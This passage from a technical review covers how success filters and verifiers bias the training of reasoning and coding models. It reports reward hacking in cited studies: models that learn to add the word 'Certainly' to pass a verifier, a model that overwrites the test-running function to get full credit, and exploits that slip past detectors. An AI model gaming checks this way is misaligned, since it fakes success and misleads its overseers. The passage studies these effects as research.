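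When the exact verifier was used at one step in ten, training that would have stalled was only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

We expect success-only imitation to stall too. Once every attempt contains "Certainly", the verifier accepts everything, and the filter no longer selects for correct answers.

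### Wrong programs that pass real tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors in tests that developers use, unlike Egashira and colleagues, who designed their errors. Zhang preregistered the main analyses, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct by GRPO on 250 short Python exercises from MBPP. In one version, the model earned its reward by passing the original tests, about three per exercise. In the other, it had to pass about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise instead. Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 steps per run.

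The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the resulting model did only 0.2 points worse on 292 new tasks. The upper confidence limit on that loss was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

To find out what had earned the extra reward, Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests and failed the new ones. The first set of rules classified 68.8 percent of them as wrong. Later versions lowered this to 59.9 and then 47.6 percent as Zhang found more faults in the new tests, such as rejecting correct code or using invalid inputs. The final figure has a wide 95 percent interval, 36 to 61 percent, because many of the programs came from the same few exercises. Counting every program that failed the new tests as wrong would have roughly doubled the number of wrong programs.

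False positives did not become more common during training. Zhang extended the experiment to 800 steps in two other model families and again found no increase, although only one of these experiments was sensitive enough to be convincing. Untrained models already made the same characteristic mistakes, which passed because the tests were weak. On the exercise that produced the most such errors, all 55 wrong programs differed from one another.

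The errors did not spread as they do in the amplification example, because a mistake that happens to pass one exercise's tests doesn't help on the next one, so the model doesn't learn to make it generally. This result comes from small models and short exercises, and larger models may be better at finding exploits that work across exercises.

A developer can locate these weak tests before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and compared the results of the two test suites. In the exercises that this check flagged, 45.9 percent of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1 percent in the others. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives.

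### Errors in training data for coding agents

Larger software tasks have more room for both kinds of error. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real bug reports with hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol looked for errors, but the researchers counted an error only if running code confirmed it. The models had to show that a test was too strict by writing a reasonable fix that the test rejected, and that a passing patch was wrong by finding a case where the patch broke something that had worked before.

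Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed, 26.1 percent were false positives by this rule. The real share could be much higher, because the rule misses incomplete fixes and another 37.3 percent of the patches were undetermined. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55 percent had a test that rejected correct fixes.

In a sample of 512 tasks, 74 percent of those the base model never solved had an overly strict test, compared with 20 percent of those it sometimes solved. Many of the problems that a success filter removes as too hard may therefore have faulty verifiers.

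More attempts at such tasks can make the data worse. In one task, the hidden test required a feature that the bug report never mentioned. Of 40 attempts, 30 did what the report asked and failed, while the only one that passed went beyond the request. Training only on successes would keep just that attempt. In another task, the test required a warning to have exact wording that the report didn't specify. Two of eight attempts passed because they reproduced the original developers' sentence, so the filter may have favoured memory of the original code over skill in fixing the problem.

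Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of cleaner data by training Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on sets of 512 tasks of matched difficulty. Averaged over three runs, models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than models trained on the original tasks. Replacing only the tasks that the base model never solved gave no such benefit, because those tasks had contributed little to training. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied about a fifth of the groups from which GRPO could learn.

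Adding tests to catch false positives had no clear effect on benchmark scores. The new tests caught a quarter of the false positives in a sample and lowered the training reward on the affected tasks by about 13 points. Scores changed by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-bench Pro, well within the variation between runs. But those benchmarks also accept some wrong patches, so they can't show whether the model had learned to write fewer of them. As in the MBPP study, false positives did not become more common during training.

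### Where a biased verifier leads

The coding studies followed one training run at a time. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyzed many rounds of generating, filtering and retraining. Their theory concerns linear regression, which estimates the coefficients θ* that connect inputs x to an outcome y. The first estimate comes from real data, and the model then trains only on data that it generated and a verifier accepted.

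The verifier has its own idea of the right coefficients, θc, and accepts a data point if:

|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

Here r sets how much disagreement about the coefficients the verifier tolerates, and σc allows for ordinary noise in the outcome. The distance between θc and θ* is the verifier's bias.

In one round, filtering makes the estimate less variable by removing erratic data, but it also biases the estimate towards θc. The model improves if the reduction in variability outweighs the bias. This is most likely when the real data set is small, the verifier is accurate and the accepted sample is large.

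Over many rounds, the pull towards θc dominates. Yi and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance from θc after k rounds is at most ρ²ᵏ times the initial value, plus a term for sampling noise, where ρ is a constant below 1. If the number of accepted examples grows without limit, the noise term vanishes and the model converges to θc. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but still to θc.

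Suppose, for example, that the true value is 10, the verifier scores 11 highest, and the model starts at 7. If each round halves the distance to 11, the estimates are 9, 10, 10.5, 10.75 and so on. The error falls from 3 to zero in two rounds, then rises towards 1. A model that started at 10.2 would get worse from the first round. The estimates would converge on the true value only if the verifier were unbiased.

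Yi and colleagues saw similar early gains in a model that generates images of handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 real images and then retrained it 40 times on the 10 percent of its own images that a second model, the verifier, rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, quality improved quickly and then levelled off close to that of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, it levelled off earlier or declined, and without a filter it deteriorated badly. The researchers also tested a small language model that wrote news summaries, keeping the summaries closest to human-written ones. It improved and then levelled off over 15 rounds.

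The regression theory doesn't apply directly to reasoning models, because an answer check accepts many different texts and there is no single point like θc for the model to approach. The closest equivalent is Brun and Sun's formula for repeated rounds. Under that formula, a model trained with a biased verifier also moves toward whatever the verifier accepts most often, right or wrong.

### Using the model's own majority vote

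Some developers have no answer key and use the model's most common answer instead. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* The model attempted each problem 32 times, and reinforcement learning rewarded the attempts that gave the most common answer.

At first this worked almost as well as training on the real answers, and at its best it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on new problems. This is partly because most rewards can be correct even when most majority answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite one such run in which only 37 percent of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92 percent of the rewards were. When the majority answer is wrong, the other wrong answers usually differ from it, so the verifier still rejects most of them.

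The protection disappears as the model's answers become more alike. On a set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One was to stop early, using real answers for 1 percent of the problems to find when performance peaked. Another was to train on fixed majority answers from the original model, which performed about as well as updating the answers during training. The third was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2026) proposes using an ensemble of models to supply the rewards, so that they depend less on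 one model's mistakes.

Occasional outside checks can help too. Gupta and Joshi report that checking the majority answer with a proof checker brought results close to those from training on real answers. In another experiment, using real answers for a carefully chosen 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse, but using them for a random 20 percent did not.

### Screening out exploits and penalising them

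A developer who knows that a verifier has a flaw can try to detect and remove the attempts that exploit it. In the amplification example, if the detector catches a share c of the exploits, an exploit passes with probability 1 − c. The share of exploits then shrinks only if 1 − c is lower than the success rate of honest attempts. The detector must therefore catch more than 60 percent of exploits when honest attempts succeed 40 percent of the time, and more than 95 percent when they succeed 5 percent of the time. If false alarms also remove honest successes, it must catch even more.

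Researchers have tested screening in reinforcement learning on LeetCode programming problems. The model, Qwen3-4B, could get full credit by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Before training, it did this or tried to in 0.09 percent of attempts. In every run without a countermeasure, the model found the loophole within about 100 steps, and the trained models used it in 79 percent of test attempts.

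Screening with a perfect detector reduced this to 0.9 percent, not zero, because some programs solved the problem and also overwrote the test function. These were real successes, so they stayed in the training data, and overwriting became more common. A related effect appeared in the coding experiment described earlier, where models learned to cheat after training on honest programs.

Screening was less reliable when a language model was the detector. It caught roughly 85 to 95 percent of the exploits but also flagged many legitimate programs, and in two of the three runs the model being trained still learned to exploit the loophole. Because few attempts at these problems succeeded legitimately, the exploits that the detector missed had a large influence on the trained model.

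The researchers also tried subtracting a penalty from the reward of every flagged attempt. With a perfect detector, this reduced exploits to about zero. Across all the detectors, exploits rose above 20 percent in one run with penalties and four with screening. However, inaccurate penalties harmed the model's programming ability more than inaccurate screening did, because they also lowered the reward for good solutions.

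A penalty can still be too small. In one run, an exploit earned a reward of 0.5 if detected and 3.5 if not. With 90 percent detection, exploits earned 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 for an ordinary failed attempt, so training could continue to reinforce them. Imitation training that uses only successful attempts can't apply penalties.

Repeated screening also selects for exploits the detector misses. Suppose a tenth of the exploits in the original example, or 0.1 percent of all attempts, always escape detection. Even if the detector catches all the others, these exploits grow to 9 percent of attempts after five rounds and 61 percent after eight. The LeetCode runs showed some sign of such a shift. In runs where the model learned the exploit, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 points during training, and in one run the model began writing much longer responses, which the language-model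 detector classified less accurately. There were too few runs to show that the model had learned to evade detection.

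## Correcting the selection with weights and rejected attempts

Before correcting the effects of a success filter, a developer should find out whether the filter is useful. The simplest test is to train one model on filtered attempts and another on the same number of attempts chosen at random.

### Whether filtering helps

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, ran this test while building OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning data. Their experiments concern distillation: DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from them. For each filter, the researchers generated 63,200 answers, applied the filter and drew 31,600 examples from what was left. These are the student's scores after training on mathematics data, in percent:

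| Answers used for training | All eight benchmarks | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 41.6 | 64.8 | 46.7 |
| Answers that passed a check by a GPT model | 40.0 | 61.4 | 48.3 |
| All 63,200 | 41.9 | 65.6 | 46.4 |

Verification lowered the mathematics score by 3.4 points, about 2.4 times the standard error of the difference. The gain in science could be due to chance. No other filter clearly beat keeping every answer, so the final collection of 1.2 million examples has no answer filter.

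The first two rows use the same teacher, student, question pool and number of examples. Their questions differ, though, because filtering out wrong answers removes more answers to hard questions. The verified set may therefore have done worse because its questions were easier.

Guha and colleagues found much the same for programs. They trained one student on 16,000 programs that passed tests written by a language model, and another on a random sample of 16,000. The first scored 36.0 percent on LiveCodeBench and the second scored 38.5 percent.

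They also retrained models on an earlier collection of about 114,000 examples, with and without its original verification. Verification raised a 32-billion-parameter student's average score from 62.1 to 64.5 percent but lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average score from 45.0 to 41.9 percent. Perhaps the larger model learned more from the content of the answers and the smaller one mainly from their form, but the experiment doesn't test this.

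A stricter verifier can do more damage. A student trained on the 83,000 examples that a rule-based checker kept from the same collection scored 22.7 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 44.0 percent for a student trained on the full collection. The difference in size may explain part of the gap. Grading also affected the results, since the student trained on the smaller set scored 55.0 percent on MATH-500 with one answer-extraction program and 82.2 percent with another.

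Despite these results, a model trained on its own successful attempts still needs the filter to improve. Without it, the model would imitate all of its attempts, and its average update would be zero. A student can learn from a teacher's unfiltered text because the teacher is better than the student.

### Weighting problems by their chance of selection

If a developer keeps the filter, weights can undo its effect on the mix of problems. Suppose the model makes N attempts at each problem and the developer keeps one success at random, if there is one. A problem then enters the training set with probability pass@N. If its solutions have an average training loss of L, its expected contribution to the total loss is pass@N · L. Giving each example a weight of 1/pass@N makes the contribution

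pass@N · (1 / pass@N) · L = L

so every problem counts equally. If the developer keeps all the successes, a problem with acceptance rate p supplies Np examples on average, and the weight is 1/(Np).

This table applies the first rule to 3,000 imaginary problems, with eight attempts at each:

| Acceptance rate | Problems | Expected examples | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
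| 0.2 | 1,000 | 832 | 1.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 77 | 12.9 | 1,000 |

The hardest problems supply 4 percent of the examples but now have a third of the weight. This uneven weighting increases random variation. Statisticians measure the effect by the *effective sample size*, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here the 1,909 weighted examples are equivalent to only about 594 equally weighted ones.

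Small acceptance rates cause most of this loss. A problem's total weight is either 1/pass@N or zero, so its variance is (1 − pass@N)/pass@N. This variance is 0.2 at an acceptance rate of 0.2, 12 at 0.01 and 124 at 0.001. If the set had only ten problems with a rate of 0.01, there would be a 45 percent chance that none produced a success. If exactly one did, its single solution would have a weight of 13.

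The developer also has to estimate the acceptance rate, and using the attempts that produced the training set biases the estimate. A problem with a true rate of 0.01 enters the set only if at least one of its eight attempts succeeds, so its observed rate is at least 0.125. The estimated weight is then at most 1.5 instead of 12.9, and the hardest group's total weight is less than 120 instead of 1,000. A second batch of eight attempts avoids this bias, but 92 percent of the time it contains no success, which makes the estimated weight infinite.

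Pooling similar problems gives a steadier estimate. The 8,000 attempts at the hardest group would contain about 80 successes, which correctly suggests an average rate of 0.01. But if half of those problems had a rate of 0.02 and the other half a rate of zero, the solvable half would receive all of the group's weight.

Many analysts cap large weights, which reduces variation but undoes part of the correction. With a cap of 5, the hardest group's share of the total weight falls from 33 to 16 percent, and the effective sample size rises from 594 to about 1,380.

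Weights also can't add new solutions. A weight of 13 makes the model learn the same text more strongly, whereas DART-Math's gains came from collecting many different solutions to hard problems. In the closest test of weighting, Guo and colleagues repeated successes until every solved problem had 16 examples, which improved both models.

Weighting can't correct for problems that no attempt solved, because they have no successful solutions to weight. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), a model that wrote demonstrations solved 768 problems without help. A student trained on those solutions scored 59.9 percent on AIME, compared with 60.6 percent for the baseline. Adding demonstrations in which hints had rescued stalled attempts raised the student's average proof score by 0.17, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.27. But students trained on more heavily hinted text tended to repeat themselves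 more.

Weights also don't correct for properties that the developer never recorded, such as whether the reasoning is sound. In the earlier example with equal numbers of easy and hard problems, equal weights would even lower the share of sound reasoning from 76 to 58 percent. Heckman's correction addresses unrecorded properties in principle, but it needs an instrument or strong assumptions.

### Making failed attempts less likely

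RLVR learns from failures by lowering their probability, which researchers call *negative reinforcement*. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* cites an experiment by Xinyu Zhu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from failures alone produced significant gains. Suqin Yuan and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that emphasising failures can improve pass@k across a wide range of k.

Negative reinforcement, which discourages wrong attempts, moves a model in the same average direction as reinforcing successes when fresh attempts are unlimited, but the two methods differ when attempts are few. In the toy model of the baker's problem, one step of size 1 that reinforces a single sound attempt raises the ratio of the sound method to doubling from 1.5 to 3.9. Reinforcing a success that doubled the 8 would instead lower the ratio to 0.5. One step that discourages a single wrong attempt raises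 the ratio only to 1.6. Learning from failures therefore depends less on which correct solution was sampled, and this may help preserve variety.

Training against a fixed set of old failures is riskier than training against fresh ones. In the toy model, discouraging a wrong answer of probability p lowers its score by 1 − p. This reduction grows as the answer becomes rarer, so repeated passes over the same failures never stop changing the model. If the developer drew new attempts instead, the failure would soon stop appearing among them.

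*Preference pairs* limit this problem by training on an accepted and a rejected attempt at the same problem. DPO, the usual method, minimises

−log σ(β · [log(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − log(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋))])

Here y₊ is the accepted attempt, y₋ is the rejected one, p₀ is the original model, and p is the model being trained. The function σ(t) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and β sets how quickly the gradient shrinks as the difference in square brackets grows.

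Because both attempts address the same problem, its difficulty can't explain why one passed and the other failed. But DPO only rewards making the accepted attempt more likely relative to the rejected one. If training halves the accepted attempt's probability and divides the rejected one's by ten, the loss falls, even though the model is less likely than before to write the correct solution. Training on pairs also doesn't guarantee variety, as the narrowing in DIVE showed.

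### Failures followed by a correct solution

Developers can also include failures in the training text, so that the model trains on the mistakes that precede a correction. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* does this with a method called TrajFusion. A teacher model attempts each problem 16 times, and TrajFusion then joins one or more wrong attempts to a correct one, with a fixed phrase between them that signals reconsideration.

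The number of wrong attempts included in the text is αru, rounded down, or a fixed maximum, whichever is smaller. Here r is the share of attempts that failed, u is the number of different wrong answers, and α is a setting. If six of eight attempts at the baker's problem fail with three different answers, and α is 1, then αru is 2.25 and the text includes two failures. The method starts with the most common wrong answers and uses the shortest attempt that reached each one.

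The comparison with rejection-sampling fine-tuning used the same problems and correct solutions. With 15,000 examples, the average score over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.9 to 34.0 percent for LLaMA3-8B and from 45.8 to 48.8 percent for DeepSeekMath-7B. With 100,000 examples, the gains were 2.5 and 2.1 points.

However, the fused examples were longer, so the models also trained on more text. Another experiment varied only which failures the examples contained, keeping the average at 1.13 per example. LLaMA3-8B scored 43.2 percent on MATH when trained on failures with different wrong answers, and 40.7 percent when the failures shared the most common wrong answer. The content of the failures therefore seems to matter, though their lengths may have differed too.

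Some of the other gains are less certain. In one test on AIME 2024, TrajFusion raised the score from 16.7 to 23.3 percent with a single attempt per problem, but the average over 16 attempts was 15.6 percent for both methods. With longer reasoning, that average rose from 36.7 to 40.8 percent.

TrajFusion excludes problems that the teacher never solved, and its training loss includes the wrong attempts, so the student learns to write mistakes as well as corrections. These are the teacher's mistakes, and the student might not make the same ones. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) cites earlier work, SCoRe, in which imitating prewritten corrections failed because of this kind of mismatch. The paper's own method keeps only corrections that start from a point the student is likely to reach.

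### Learning to recover

Agents that operate a computer may not see the effect of a mistake until long after they make it. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 619 failed attempts by six agents at tasks that often spanned several applications. The typical mistake became visible 17 steps after the agent made it. An agent trained only on clean successes sees few examples of how to find and repair such a mistake.

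Hu and colleagues created these examples from real failures. They compared each failed attempt with a correct run to find the decisive mistake, then cut off the attempt at some point after it. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continued from there with hints about the mistake. If 24 continuations with increasingly detailed hints failed, a teacher model tried once. For each task, they kept the first continuation that succeeded and deleted the hints from it. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 of these recoveries. The earlier mistakes stayed in the context, but the model was not trained to imitate them.

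As a control, they trained the same base model on successful attempts at the same training tasks, with the same total number of tokens. These are the results, in percent:

| Training data | Noticed the mistake | Completed the task after a mistake | Completed MyPCBench tasks from the start | Completed Odysseys tasks from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 24.1 |
| Successful attempts | 23.6 | 0.3 | 13.8 | 28.4 |
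| Recoveries | 35.2 | 1.9 | 24.5 | 34.9 |

In the three completion columns, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Recovery training clearly helped the agent notice mistakes, but the agent still almost never completed a task after making one. Noticing a mistake was often not enough for other agents either. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6 percent of attempts succeeded when the agent noticed the mistake, and 12.2 percent when it didn't.

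Every test of whether the agent noticed mistakes began after a real one, so an agent that always suspected a mistake would have scored 100 percent. The results from a clean start make constant suspicion a less likely explanation, because it would probably have hurt performance there. The gain on Odysseys, whose websites were not part of the training environment, suggests that the benefit wasn't limited to familiar applications.

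The control holds the model, the tasks and the amount of text constant. It doesn't separate the value of training on mistakes from the value of the hints, because the model that wrote the recoveries had been given hints about the mistake. A further control could use hinted continuations that start from correct states.

*RS-Claw-Evolution* (Ouyang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea for agents that analyse satellite images. It keeps successful attempts that include failed actions and leaves those actions and their error messages in the context, but trains only on the other actions. GLM-5's training treats mistakes similarly.

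This *masking* depends on detecting the mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues mask an action if it causes an error message or breaks a rule of the task, but an agent that copies records from the wrong year may get no error message. The same test might miss most of the mistakes in Hu and colleagues' data, where 57.3 percent came from planning or perception and 19.1 percent from carrying out an action.

### Imitating attempts that failed

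Some developers train directly on failed attempts, without adding a correction. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, tested this with agents that type commands into a computer terminal. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the teacher, and two sizes of Qwen3 were the students. This table shows the share of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that the students completed after training on different sets of the teacher's attempts:

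| Teacher's attempts | Number | 8-billion-parameter student | 32-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2,500 | 3.5% | 16.1% |
| Successful | 8,100 | 10.5% | 20.6% |
| Successful, with no error messages | 1,700 | 7.9% | 19.1% |
| Successful, on hard tasks | 1,100 | 7.1% | 13.8% |

The larger student learned something from the failures, since it scored only about 3.5 percent before training. Training it on failures from DeepSeek-V3.2 even worked slightly better than training it on 8,100 successes from Claude Opus 4.6, which gave it a score of about 15.5 percent.

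This doesn't show that failures are as useful as successes from the same teacher, because the sets differ in size and tasks. For the smaller student, 1,100 successes worked twice as well as 2,500 failures, so the number of examples can't explain why the failures did badly. For the larger student, training on the failures gave a result between those of the two smaller sets of successes. A fair test would match the number of attempts and the difficulty of the tasks.

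Yang and colleagues attribute the value of DeepSeek-V3.2's attempts to its habit of inspecting files before changing them. To test this, they compared successful attempts at the same hard tasks. The larger student scored 14.6 percent when trained on attempts with more relevant inspections and 11.8 percent when trained on those with fewer. A pass-or-fail check doesn't record this habit, but a developer can measure it and select for it.

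More mistakes in the training text did not help by themselves. For each hard task, the researchers compared the teacher's longest and shortest successful attempts. The longest averaged 3.8 steps with errors and the shortest 2.7, but the larger student scored 12.7 percent after training on the longest and 13.9 percent after training on the shortest. The recovery experiment differs because it trained the agent only on what to do after a mistake.

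Two studies of written reasoning also found value in wrong answers. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared 1,000 attempts with the 421 that were correct, and argues that the wrong ones still teach useful reasoning. The filter removed mostly long attempts at hard problems, but it also removed more than half of the data. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), student models sometimes learned more from a stronger model's wrong solutions than from correct solutions written by people. The two sets of solutions differed in who wrote them as well as in correctness, so the comparison can't show that wrong solutions are better than correct ones from the same model.

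### What a developer can measure

Most of these corrections need information that a success filter normally discards. The easiest precaution is to save the number of attempts and successes for every problem. With these counts, a developer can report the acceptance rate and share of training examples for each difficulty level. The difficulty labels should come from separate attempts or an outside source, because a lucky success makes a problem look easier than it is.

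Problems without a success should be counted separately. The number of attempts on each also matters, because eight failures in a row are compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 31 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

The developer should also audit random samples of both accepted and rejected attempts, because accepted attempts alone don't show what share of correct answers the verifier rejects or what share of wrong answers it accepts. Suppose a verifier accepts 2,500 of 10,000 attempts, and an audit finds that 5 percent of the accepted answers are wrong and 4 percent of the rejected ones are right. The model then gave about 2,675 correct answers, of which the verifier rejected 300, or 11 percent. It gave about 7,325 wrong answers, of which the verifier accepted 125, or 1.7 percent.

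The same audit can check whether the reasoning is sound, which shows how much the filter improves the reasoning and how much unsound reasoning it lets through. The audit should oversample hard problems, then weight the results to restore the original proportions. Small audits leave a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers find 10 errors in 200 accepted answers, the true error rate could plausibly be between 3 and 9 percent.

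To find out whether the range of solvable problems has narrowed, the developer can compare *pass@k* on new problems before and after training. If c of n attempts at a problem are correct, an unbiased estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one success in 16 attempts, the estimate of pass@8 is 0.50. Inserting the observed rate of 1/16 into 1 − (1 − p)^k would give only 0.40.

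Estimating pass@k requires independent attempts with the same sampling settings. Hariri and colleagues point out that solutions from a tree search usually depend on one another, so a pass@k calculated from them applies only to that batch. The most useful values of k are 1 and the number of attempts planned for the next round.

*Calibration on held-out problems* needs a similar comparison before and after training, with wrong answers included. If calibration is poor, failed attempts can help correct it, as in CalibSFT. Small differences may be noise. For 100 answers with a true accuracy of 80 percent, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

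The developer can also measure *how far the policy moved*, and compare the distance with what selection alone would produce. Let Z be the original model's acceptance rate on a problem and s the trained model's rate. The developer samples accepted attempts from the trained model and averages the logarithm of the ratio between their new and old probabilities. If training keeps the correct solutions in their original proportions, the average is log(s/Z). Any excess is the KL divergence of the new distribution of accepted attempts from the old one:

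excess = average of log(p_new(y)/p_old(y)) − log(s/Z)

For example, if training raises the acceptance rate on the baker's problem from 0.25 to 0.90, log(s/Z) is about 1.3. If the measured average is 5.3, the excess is 4.0, so training has changed which accepted solutions the model writes as well as how often it succeeds. The change may be only in wording, so the developer still has to read some solutions to find out whether the model has lost a method.
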